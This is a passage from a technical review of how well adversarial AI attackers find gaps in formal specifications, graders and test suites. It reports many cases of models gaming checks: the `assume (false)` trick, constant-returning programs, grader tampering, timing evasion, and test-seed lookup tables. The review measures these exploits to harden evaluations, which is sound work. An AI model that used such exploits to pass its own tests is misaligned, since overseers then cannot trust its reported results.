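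Biyani and Dvijotham made one of the few direct comparisons between planted and real faults. They collected 22 real contradictions between tests and intended behaviour from recent GitHub projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected 9 of them (41%), compared with 57.0% of the planted ones. It called 12 inconclusive and wrongly passed one. With only 22 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 61%, so the drop may be due to chance. The researchers found the cases by searching for complaints such as "wrong assertion", so the sample contains only faults that somebody had noticed.

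Suppose the generator finds 90% of the natural faults that resemble the planted ones and none of the others. The experimenters still report a likelihood ratio of 10, but the true ratio depends on how common the other faults are.

| Share of natural faults unlike the planted ones | True likelihood ratio | Probability of adequacy after a failed search (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 97.6% |
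| 10% | 5.3 | 95.5% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 92.5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 87.9% |

Planting more faults of the same kind narrows the interval around 10 without correcting this error, which makes the wrong figure look more reliable. A better generator helps, but if it cannot reach a quarter of natural faults, the ratio cannot exceed 4 even if it finds all the rest.

The calibration can also underestimate how well the search works. If the experimenters plant unusually subtle gaps, such as a sorting specification that fails only for lists of exactly 1,000 elements, the generator may find a smaller share of them than of the cruder mistakes that specification authors usually make.

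Experimenters can reduce the mismatch by planting several kinds of fault, including narrowed preconditions, and reporting a detection rate for each. They can also reintroduce real faults by undoing corrections that an author made to a specification. Amaral and colleagues used bug fixes in this way but deliberately ignored changes to specifications, so those changes are still available for such an experiment. They have the same bias as the GitHub sample, though, because authors repair only the faults they learn of.

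## AI generators set against formal specifications

Experimenters have also had language models write programs for specifications in which nobody had planted a fault. Some told the model to look for a bad program. Others only rewarded it for passing the verifier, and it produced bad programs because those programs earned the reward.

### A filter for trivial programs

AlphaVerus, a Dafny-to-Verus translator built by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2024, discarded a translation if its exploit model found a trivial program that verified. The system reused successful translations as examples for later ones, so a translation with an empty specification could otherwise have caused the same fault in many others. The exploit model received the translated specification without the Dafny source, along with some exploits that had worked before. It was prompted for a trivial solution, usually one to five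 lines long and usually returning a constant. One example in the prompt was a function for computing powers of 2 whose postcondition required only that the result equal itself.

The exploit model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote 32 answers for each specification. AlphaVerus collected 579 exploits this way and kept 247 translations.

To see what the filtering contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues switched it off and continued with 100 programs. AlphaVerus then produced translations that Verus accepted for a large share of them, mainly by writing `assume (false)`, a debugging statement that makes Verus accept any program. The trick appeared in one translation, which was then used as an example, and it soon spread to all the programs. After the researchers blocked debugging statements, the model wrote trivial specifications or used a rarer statement that permits infinite loops.

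This ablation removed three filters at once, so it doesn't measure the exploit model's own contribution. The other two filters were a list of forbidden statements, which would have caught `assume (false)` by itself, and a comparison model that checked each translated specification against its Dafny source.

A specification that survived had withstood 32 attempts by the exploit model. If the attempts were independent, this model's success rate per attempt with this prompt was probably below about 9%. The model was also weak at writing verified programs, solving only 11.8% of a set of such tasks when given a few examples and 256 tries per task. This weakness matters less for programs that just return a constant, which often need almost no proof, than for longer programs. Survival was therefore fair evidence that no very short program would satisfy the specification, but weak evidence of anything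 more.

Aggarwal and colleagues print an example translation with a fault that no search for degenerate programs could expose. The original Dafny function starts at 0 and, at each step *n*, subtracts *n* if the running value is greater than *n* and otherwise adds it. Its first values are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 2. The translated specification instead requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. Because the specification allows exactly one output for each input, every program that satisfies it returns the same wrong answers. The comparison model had access to the source but did not reject the translation.

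### Stronger attackers

For VeriScale, Bai and colleagues gave the attacker the task description as well as the specification, and did not ask it for a proof. They started from the 189 Lean tasks in VERINA, each of which has a description, a trusted precondition and a reference program. The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-5.3-Codex proposed inputs for each task, and an automatic tool made many variations on them.
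2. The trusted precondition separated valid inputs from invalid ones, and the reference program supplied the right output for each valid input.
3. Six other models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote specifications for the task.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex attacked each specification with five programs that were meant to satisfy the postcondition but be wrong according to the description.
5. The team ran these programs on the valid inputs and kept every output that differed from the reference program's but satisfied the model-written postcondition.

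The attack prompt suggested strategies such as returning a constant, returning the input unchanged, or making up data of the right length. It also prohibited tricks with Lean itself, such as redefining equality.

For a sorting task, the attacking programs included one that returned an empty list, one that returned a list of zeros, and one that reversed the input. Reversing [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] sorts it, so tests that contained only descending lists would not have caught the third program.

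The team dropped constraints from the trusted specification whenever the attacker failed, so the tests mix outputs from real weaknesses with outputs from weaknesses the team created. The tests therefore do not provide a detection rate for the attacker.

The new tests contained an average of 1,114 wrong outputs per task, compared with 13 in the original benchmark. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.78% (130 tasks) to 44.44% (84 tasks), so about a third of the specifications that passed the original tests failed the new ones. The attacker accounts for only part of the drop, because the team also added many correct outputs and invalid inputs, which expose other kinds of fault.

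In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger attack that almost always failed. They had AI agents write specifications for real software issues, mostly from SWE-bench, in three verification languages and in structured English. An AI auditor that had not seen the correct fix then tried to write a program that satisfied the specification but that a reader of the issue would call wrong. It succeeded for two of the 3,002 specifications, and the result was inconclusive for two more.

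Ma and colleagues point out that the result was close to zero by construction. Whenever an attack succeeded while they were building the benchmark, they sent the specification back for revision. The final count therefore mostly shows that they kept revising until this auditor, with this budget, found no more successful attacks. About a quarter of the specifications were in structured English, so no verifier could check the auditor's programs against them.

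The same kind of audit gave very different results on specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 had written without this cycle of attack and revision, rejecting 39% to 54% of them, depending on the language. Only 3% to 6% of the specifications failed because a wrong program could satisfy the conditions on the functions they covered, while 37% to 52% failed because they did not cover all the behaviour that the issue required. A fix often involves several functions, and a specification might describe one of them perfectly and leave the others unconstrained. An attacker that concentrates on the functions in the specification will miss this fault.

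### Specifications as a training reward

A model can also exploit a specification without being asked to. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 Dafny tasks from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark and held out another 265 for validation. Each prompt contained the specification and a description of the task. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. Answers that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof earned nothing.

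The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. At that peak, at least 53% of the programs must have passed verification, even if all the others earned the 0.1 reward for compiling.

Tan then read the model's logged answers to five of the held-out tasks. The verified answers were often very short, and as training went on the model settled into repeating them. The postcondition for a task about packing cowbells into boxes required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0. The postcondition for another task, about the area of a farm, required the result to equal a helper function's output, and the model just called the helper.

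Tan classes both as specification hacking, but only the constant is a degenerate implementation in the sense used here. The program that calls the helper returns whatever area the specification defines, so it works for a user if the helper is right. It still defeats the purpose of the training exercise, which was to have the model write the algorithm itself. Five tasks are too few to show how common either behaviour was among the 265.

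To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny specifications in the full benchmark for difficulty, leaked solutions and faithfulness to the description. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A model trained on these finished with a held-out reward of 0.097, compared with 0.539 at the end of the original run. The difference does not measure how much of the original reward came from exploits, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new run drew on more sources and used a different answer format.

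During the original run, the model wrote eight answers to each training task on each of about 13 passes through the data. That made roughly 106 answers per specification, only about three times as many as AlphaVerus's exploit model wrote. But training on some specifications also affected how the model answered others. It had never trained on the cowbell task and got only one attempt at each validation check, yet it returned a constant that verified.

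The same pressure affects models that write specifications. *Re:Form* describes a model that earned a reward when Dafny could verify existing code against a specification the model had written. The model learned to write weak specifications that passed trivially, so the team added a reward that compares specifications logically.

### Exploits that survived a review

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) reports a related problem from a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. In each one, a Python function that AlphaEvolve could not change calculated the score.

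Before an experiment began, a critique agent checked the setup for known ways of getting a high score without solving the problem. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common exploits, but other exploits often emerged during the run. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own list type and redefined "length". Participants often ran a short experiment, checked the output, and restarted with a corrected setup before committing to a run of several days.

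The study is based on interviews and usage records, and it does not report how often exploits got past the critique agent. Its targets were ordinary Python functions. A program that redefines "length" can make Python code get the wrong length for an object, but a formal specification normally fixes what length means (though proof checkers can have flaws of their own). The comparison is still useful because many reviews of formal specifications, like the critique agent, look for known patterns without running a search.

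### When the attacker cannot finish the proof

A search that requires verified programs also fails when the generator finds a gap in the specification but cannot prove that its program complies. How often this happens depends on how good the generator is at writing proofs.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes most base models as far weaker at proof than at programming. Its team trained a separate model that wrote only proofs. Whenever the main model submitted a program, this specialist replaced only the proof, and the system kept the better version. With the specialist, 93.5% of held-out Dafny tasks verified, compared with 88.7% without it. On SWE-Proof tasks, the figures were 100% and 87.5%. These were ordinary programming tasks, but an adversarial generator searching for degenerate implementations could use a specialist in the same way.

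Suppose a generator can write a degenerate program for 90% of the specification gaps it encounters. If it can prove 90% of those programs correct, its detection rate is 0.81, and a failed search raises the probability that the specification is adequate from 80% to 95.5%. If it can prove only 30% of them correct, the detection rate is 0.27, and the probability rises to 84.6%.

Proof difficulty also makes the search worse at finding subtle gaps than crude ones. If a sorting specification requires only ascending order, the generator can return an empty list and has almost nothing to prove. If the specification also requires the same members as the input, the generator can sort the list and drop duplicates, but it then has to prove nearly as much as it would for a correct sort. An unstable sort of records needs the full proof that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. A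 search that requires proofs may therefore fail mainly because the remaining exploits are as hard to verify as a correct program.

Time limits can also cause a valid exploit to be recorded as a failure. When Ma and colleagues checked their own reference programs with Nagini, a verifier for Python, the median time was 18 seconds, but the slowest 5% took about a minute or more, and one took almost five minutes. An attacker with a one-minute limit could therefore write a valid exploit that Nagini doesn't finish checking in time.

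### Running the specification on outputs

Misu and colleagues test a specification on a single wrong output, so the attacker does not need a proof about the whole program, but their verifier must still prove that the specification accepts that output. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this proof too, by extending a feature of Verus so that it compiles a specification into an ordinary Rust function. Given an input and an output, the function returns "true" if the specification accepts the pair and "false" otherwise.

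The attacker's task is then much easier, because it needs to find only one wrong output that the specification accepts. For example, the sorting specification requires the output to be in ascending order and have the same members as the input. A program that always returns [1, 3] is wrong for the input [2, 5], so it cannot be proved to satisfy the specification. But the specification accepts [1, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3], which shows that it allows a duplicate to be dropped. VeriScale can use outputs from failed exploits like this one.

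This method cannot check every specification, because some cannot run. Huang and colleagues had to exclude Dafny specifications that refer to proof-only functions or make statements about an unlimited range of values. Other checks run but end without an answer. On VERINA's original tests, undecided checks left Claude Opus 4.7's score for writing specifications between 64.55% and 77.78%. With VeriScale's larger test set, the range narrowed to between 45.50% and 50.26%, partly because a single definite failure settles a specification's result even if other checks are undecided.

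The tests also miss any fault that their inputs and outputs do not expose. Huang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by prompting a language model for wrong outputs that their tests might have missed, then generating more tests from its answer. They stop if the model rates the tests as adequate, so the result still depends on which wrong outputs the model can identify.

A search for verified programs does not require choosing inputs in advance, because the proof covers all of them. But someone still has to find an input on which the program is wrong, or recognise the fault by reading the code. It therefore makes sense to test outputs first, which takes little effort and does not depend on skill at proof, and to use proofs for specifications that cannot be executed or that leave many checks undecided.

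### Prompted attacks and sustained optimisation

The searches differ in the number of attempts, the need for a proof and the attacker's goal.

| Search | Attempts per specification or experiment | Proof needed? | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 32 | Yes | A trivial program that verifies |
| Bai and colleagues | 5 | No | A wrong program that the postcondition accepts |
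| Ma and colleagues | Limited by a budget | Yes, except for structured English | A wrong program that verifies |
| Tan | About 106 | Yes | Any program that verifies |
| Bäuerle and colleagues | Up to tens of thousands | No | A higher score |

A model prompted to attack a specification searches directly for wrong programs, which makes it efficient. Bai and colleagues, for example, spent only $58.89 on model calls to build their enlarged tests. But the prompt also affects which wrong programs the model writes. AlphaVerus's exploit model was unlikely to submit a full sorting algorithm that dropped duplicates, because its prompt called for a few lines of trivial code.

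Sustained optimisation can find strategies that nobody has listed, and it can build on partial successes. Its weakness as a test is that a correct program earns the same reward as a degenerate one. If a model can already write and verify a correct sort, the reward does not push it towards returning an empty list, even if that would also pass. Training is most likely to expose a weak specification when a correct program is hard to write and the exploit is easy to find, as was probably the case for the small model that Tan trained. A specification may still have a large gap even if a capable model trained on it only ever writes correct programs.

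The training method can also miss rare exploits. Tan used a method that compares several answers to the same task and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the reward is simply pass or fail, and each of *K* answers passes independently with probability *p*, the chance that their results differ is

1 − *pᴷ* − (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*.

Suppose a model can't do a task honestly but writes a working exploit in one of every 1,000 answers on average. If it is trained on eight answers at a time, the chance that their scores differ is about 0.8%. Over 106 answers, it has only about a 10% chance of finding the exploit at least once. Once it does, training makes the exploit more likely, and the model may soon use it almost every time. Two training runs on the same specification can therefore end very differently, depending on whether the model finds the exploit.

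The choice between a prompted attack and a training run depends partly on how people will use the specification. If a model will write one program for it, a few dozen attempts by a similar model prompted to attack the specification are a reasonable test. If the specification will serve as a training reward, a better test is a short training run followed by a close reading of the programs that earned the reward.

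Experimenters could combine the two approaches by training the attacker itself, rewarding it only when its program verifies but the recogniser flags the program as wrong. A correct program would then earn no reward, so finding an easy correct solution would no longer end the search. AlphaVerus did something like this on a small scale by giving its exploit model earlier successes as examples. The attacker might instead learn to write correct programs that the recogniser wrongly flags, for example by reordering lists whose order does not matter.

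## What a stronger attacker finds after a weaker one has failed

People may rely on a specification for years while the models that write programs for it improve, so it matters whether one attacker's failure predicts that a stronger one will also fail. Most studies that compare attackers of different strength on the same target use test suites, not formal specifications.

A test suite is a partial specification that restricts the output only on the inputs it tests. Some exploits depend on this, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. A postcondition that covers every input rules these exploits out. Other exploits tamper with the software that runs the tests. The success rates below therefore do not carry over to Dafny or Lean. The comparison between attackers carries over better, because an attacker can miss a gap in either kind of specification. The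 difference between attackers may be larger for formal specifications, since the stronger model is usually also better at proving that its exploit meets the specification.

### The same 49 tasks and two attackers

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026, revised November) gives the clearest comparison. Its targets were 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Each task has a description of an issue in a real project, a test suite, and the accepted fix, called the reference patch.

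The attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not return. For each task, it proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one of those inputs.

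Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it did so only by returning the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks. In one of those 11, the patch changed the program's behaviour only when it found one of two named test functions among its callers.

With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three independent runs, and 35 tasks across all three. Sonnet 4 had broken 11, so Sonnet 5.5 broke at least 24 of the 38 tasks (63%) that had withstood Sonnet 4. Extra attempts do not explain the whole difference, because each run alone broke at least 17 of the 38.

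Sonnet 4's failure on a task was limited evidence that Sonnet 5.5 would fail too. All three Sonnet 5.5 runs failed on 14 of the 49 tasks (29%), and on at most 14 of the 38 tasks where Sonnet 4 had failed (37%). Knowing that Sonnet 4 had failed on a task therefore raises the odds that Sonnet 5.5 also failed by a factor of at most about 1.5.

Repeated runs of Sonnet 5.5 also broke different sets of tasks. Each run that broke 28 tasks missed 7 that another run broke. Rajan reports that 29 tasks were broken in at least two runs, which together with the run totals implies that 21 were broken in all three, 8 in exactly two and 6 in only one. Dividing the 6 tasks broken only once by the 3 runs, following the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimator, gives a rough forecast of about 2 new tasks in a fourth run. Some of the misses may have occurred because between 7 and 21 patches in each run returned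 no test result. The forecast also doesn't account for exploits that only a better model can write.

An attacker's knowledge matters as well as its strength. Without the excerpt from the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5 showed only 14, 18 and 15 tasks to be hackable. It also returned the reference fix more often, in 28 of its 91 passing patches, against 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. When a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix itself, though the model may also have remembered some fixes from training. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would have counted these correct fixes as evidence of flaws in the test suite.

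### Different from the reference, or wrong

A patch that differs from the reference may still be a valid fix, so a task can be "hackable" here even if its tests never accepted a wrong program. Rajan therefore gives a stricter count, which includes a task only if the patch and the reference behave differently on an input stated in the issue. By that count, Sonnet 4 broke 4 of the 49 tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 broke 12, 11 and 9 in its three runs. These rates are much lower than under the looser count, but Sonnet 5.5 still broke more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4 in every run.

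A person also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks had a genuine hack. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so there is no comparable figure for the stronger model.

An audit of training data gives a better idea of how many differences are faults and how many are harmless. A research team had trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on records of coding agents at work, keeping only those in which the agent's patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with their reference patches and found that 530 (61%) behaved differently on at least one input, including 169 (19%) that did so on an input the issue describes.

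Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless patches typically differed from the reference in ordering, formatting or random draws. In 15 cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. One of the wrong patches checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

A different model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first reviewer called wrong and called another 32 wrong. The share of wrong patches among the 873 is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either reviewer's judgment is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. The proportions may also differ for the 49 attacked tasks, because the agents in the training data were trying to solve the issue and the attackers were trying not to solve it.

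### A failed attack on science tasks

In the November revision, Rajan also tested Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose tasks call for scientific outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. A program called a grader decides whether each output is acceptable. The attacker was an agent running Sonnet 5.5, with one attempt of up to an hour per task. It was told to work out what the grader probably checked, build a substitute grader, and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading or tampering with the real tests. It failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

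By the rule of three, 0 successes in 61 tasks suggests that this attacker would succeed on fewer than about 5% of similar tasks. That estimate applies only to this attacker, so it doesn't show that nearly all the graders were sound.

Rajan got a different answer with a much simpler method, which was to damage the reference solution's own outputs in known ways and submit them to the real graders. The 780 damaged outputs included rescaled values, added noise, shuffled rows and missing numbers, and making them required no language model. Of the 40 graders tested, 5 accepted an output that was clearly wrong. One was supposed to check tables listing the best value found and where it occurred, but it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value, so it gave full marks when every location was missing. Another accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. The attacking agent had finished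 four of these five tasks without fooling the grader on any of them.

The two methods can reveal different faults. The agent had no correct answer to start from, so it could exploit a loose check only if it could also pass the strict ones. To exploit the grader that didn't check locations, it would first have had to find the right minimum, which may be most of the scientific work. Damaging a correct output avoids that work, because everything the grader checks is already right.

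A formal specification can have the same combination of strict and loose parts. Suppose a route-planning program must return the length of the shortest route and the list of towns along it, but the postcondition constrains only the length. An adversarial generator cannot satisfy this with a few trivial lines, because it still has to compute the shortest length and prove it correct. A weak generator will therefore fail, even though the specification would accept any list of towns. Taking one correct output, emptying the list and checking whether the specification still accepts it would expose the gap.

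Testing with damaged outputs requires a correct output to start from, and it cannot reveal a shortcut for producing a correct-looking one. In a separate attack on the same benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 saw the tests and broke one of 67 tasks. The task was to decode data stored in DNA, but the program regenerated the hidden message from the fixed random seed in the grader. This output was correct, so damaging the reference output would not have found the exploit.

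### Suites hardened against a weaker attacker

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an attacker tries to exploit a test suite, a fixer repairs the suite after each successful attack, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. A suite counts as robust once the attacker fails three times in a row. Gemini 3 Flash served as attacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the repaired suites.

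One target was a task from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. When Gemini 3 Flash could not read the test code and had no access to repairs made for other tasks, the loop stopped at its second round. Against the resulting tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its attempts, the same rate as against the original suite, so the weaker attacker's failure did not predict how Opus 4.7 would do.

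When Gemini 3 Flash could read the test code, the loop ran for eight rounds, and neither stronger model succeeded in any of 49 attempts afterward. Reading the code helped the weak model notice unusual attacks. On another KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. One attacker slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No attacker used this trick in 49 attempts without access to the code.

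A hardened suite can also withstand attacks because it has become too strong. In the full version of the loop, repairs spread from one task to another, and no attack on the matrix task succeeded from the eighth round on. But the final suite rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models. The repairs had blocked a common method of loading code, and Zhong and colleagues had checked them only against a fixed reference solution that did not use it. Relaxing two of the defences raised the honest pass rate to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7 without allowing any blocked attack to succeed.

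Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tried a later version of the loop on 310 tasks. First, they moved the tests into a separate environment that the agent under test could not alter. A weaker model from the GPT-5.6 family, which could see the test code, then attacked and repaired each suite for up to 15 rounds. Finally, Claude Opus 5 attacked each original and each hardened suite three times. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of these attacks succeeded.

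| Benchmark | Code hidden, original | Code hidden, hardened | Code shown, original | Code shown, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 command-line tasks) | 87.3% | 17.6% | 100% | 71.6% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 98.1% | 0% | 100% | 88.7% |
| SETA (155 automatically built command-line tasks) | 99.4% | 50.3% | 100% | 86.5% |

Hardening by a weaker model worked well when the test code was hidden. Of the 295 tasks Opus 5 had originally broken, 201 withstood its three attempts after hardening. When the code was shown, Opus 5 still broke most tasks. The results with the code shown are more comparable to formal verification, because a model that writes a verified program can always see the specification.

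More effort from the weak attacker helped, but the gains shrank. With the test code shown, Opus 5 broke 99.0% of the Terminal Bench tasks before the first round of the loop, 84.3% after two rounds, 74.5% after ten and 71.6% after fifteen.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues describe two cases that ended with nearly the same record. In one, the task was to write a fast program for averaging large arrays. The attacker's first three exploits altered the reference program's code or saved outputs, or copied those outputs as answers, and each led to a repair. Its next program returned correct results while the tests checked them and zeros while the tests measured speed. After a fourth repair, the attacker wrote a program that computed one correct result and reused it. After a fifth, three attacks failed and the loop marked the suite as robust. Opus 5, the stronger attacker, then moved the real computation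 to the CPU, where the timing tool did not measure it.

The other task was to repair a program that shuts down its worker processes. After the fourth repair, three attacks failed and the loop stopped in the same way. This time Opus 5 failed in all three of its attempts, even when shown the test code. The final round gave no sign of which suite would hold against Opus 5. Even for the same attacker, three failures in three independent attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above 63%.

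Repairs by people do not remove the problem. Engineers spent 404 hours revising the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and repaired or withdrew 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the revised tasks, once without the tests and once with them. It broke 23, counting only patches that failed an additional test that the reference passed. A similar attack on Terminal-Bench 4.1 broke 2 of 62 tasks. One required a proof in Lean, and the attacker wrote a proof command that disabled Lean's final check. That weakness was in how the grader ran Lean, so even an adequate specification would not have helped.

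### 1,300 runs without a successful exploit

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of failed search in *SWE-Marathon*. Their benchmark has 20 long programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. Before release, they had agents attack the tasks, and they fixed 12 exploits. They then ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, using the ordinary task instructions.

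A review of the records of all 1,300 runs, aided by an LLM judge, found 132 in which the agent submitted a deliberate attempt to bypass the tests. None earned a passing score. In one, the agent replaced a check for invalid programs with code that recognised the invalid programs in the visible tests. This attempt failed because the scoring system rebuilt its tests from the language specification.

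This is good evidence that the defences stop the kinds of attack these agents tried. It is weaker evidence that no run was rewarded for cheating, because the audit can find only attacks that leave traces in the record or set off a defence. A run that exploited a gap without doing either would look like a legitimate success. Desai and colleagues warn that "tripwires are not proofs", and they have not measured how often such runs occur.

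The models also tested the defences less than the number of runs suggests. The 132 identified bypass attempts were on only 10 of the 20 tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 1 of 200. Opus 4.7's lack of successful exploits is therefore weak evidence about what it could do if someone asked it to attack. When Zhong and colleagues asked it to attack the KernelBench suite, it broke the suite in 61% of its attempts.

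Even a deliberate attack can fail to test anything. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) submitted 80 faulty commands to a tool that checks whether structured data has the required form. The tool accepted none, but only because it could not parse any of them, so the attack never reached the checks. A search that counts attempts should leave out those that never reach the checks.

### How long a failed search stays informative

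A failed search can support the claim that the specification is adequate. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate of the attacker that ran the search, so it does not change when better models appear. A failed search can also support the claim that the model now writing programs will not find an exploit, but this claim weakens whenever people switch to a more capable model.

A stronger attacker's results can show that a weaker attacker's failure was weaker evidence than it seemed. Sonnet 4 broke 11 of the 49 tasks, and at least 35 are now known to be breakable, so its detection rate against the known gaps is at most 0.31. If there are no false alarms, a failed search at that rate raises the probability that a specification is adequate from 80% to only about 85%. Sonnet 4's results alone were not enough to calculate this limit. Each additional gap found in the same 49 tasks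 that Sonnet 4 missed would lower the estimated detection rate further.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the limit matters less when the attacker and the model that will do the work are from the same generation. Such models can produce similar attacks, so the working model is unlikely to find one that the attacker missed. For later generations, they recommend updating the attacker periodically.

Rajan's figures partly support this. Of the 21 tasks that withstood one of the 28-task runs of Sonnet 5.5, 14 (67%) also withstood the other two. Of the tasks that withstood Sonnet 4, at most 37% withstood all three Sonnet 5.5 runs. A failed run was thus a better guide to the same model than to a stronger one, though the comparison is uneven because the first figure covers two further runs and the second covers three. But a third of the tasks that withstood one Sonnet 5.5 run fell to another, so repeating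 a failed search with the same model can overturn its result.

Repeating the search is fairly cheap. The model calls for Rajan's three attacker runs cost $10.18, and the hardening loop that Zeng, Zhong and colleagues ran on Terminal Bench cost about $1.45 per task. People who rely on a specification can repeat the attack several times with each model they plan to use, and again when they change models. They can also save every exploit and damaged output that exposed a fault and rerun them after each change to the specification. Those checks do not depend on which model is strongest, but they cover only faults already found.

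## When the generator and the specification's author share blind spots

A stronger model finds gaps that a weaker one misses, but it can still misread a task in the same way as the specification's author. A misreading or omission common to the author and the adversarial generator is a *shared blind spot*, and repeating the search with the same generator does little to expose the resulting fault.

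### Gaps that do not look like gaps

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty precondition requires the list to be strictly increasing, which excludes lists with repeats, such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Each number in a strictly increasing list occurs only once, so the word "leftmost" has no effect, and an ordinary binary search, which stops at any match, will verify. When that search looks for 20 in the excluded list, it starts in the middle and returns position 2 instead of 1.

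A generator that allows for repeated elements can write this binary search, run it on the excluded list and report the wrong answer. If the generator instead treats "sorted" as "strictly increasing", as the specification's author did, it has no reason to try that list and may reject it as invalid if somebody else does.

Forgetting the empty list has the same effect. Suppose a function should return the position of the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. If the specification's author forgets the empty case and requires at least one element, a program that crashes on an empty list will verify. A generator that omits the same case tests its programs only on non-empty lists, where they work.

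Such a search may fail because the generator never writes a program that exploits the gap, or because it writes one and misclassifies it as correct. The second is more likely with the binary search, a textbook program that the generator may well write, verify and then discard as a correct solution. More attempts and better proof skills make the generator more likely to write an exploit, but they do not help if the exploit is then misclassified.

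A model can fail to recognise an error even when it has the knowledge to recognise it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open-source models without a built-in reasoning phase, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference.

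This suggests presenting the specification to the generator as someone else's work, even if the same model wrote it, though that may not help much with mistakes the model makes naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### A limit that more attempts cannot raise

Suppose that a share *b* of inadequate specifications have their fault in a shared blind spot, where the search never succeeds. For the other inadequate specifications, each run finds the fault with probability *c*, independently of the other runs. The probability that *n* runs all miss the fault is

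*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

More runs shrink the second term towards zero but leave *b* unchanged. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a failed search is 1 divided by this miss rate, so it cannot exceed 1/*b*. With *b* = 0.3, the limit is about 3.3. By Bayes' rule, prior odds of 4 to 1 that the specification is adequate can then rise to at most 13.3 to 1, a probability of 0.93.

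The table shows the probability of adequacy after failed runs with *c* = 0.5, starting from 80%.

| Failed runs | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 97.5% | 93.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 97.6% | 93.0% |

The blind spot makes little difference after one run. After ten, experimenters who assume *b* is 0 when it is really 0.3 will put the remaining chance of a fault at 0.02% instead of 7%.

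Real faults do not divide neatly into invisible ones and ones that every attacker finds equally easily. A theory from research on fault-tolerant software covers the cases in between. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked how often such versions would fail together. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

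E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Programs whose authors never communicated will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% that independence predicts.

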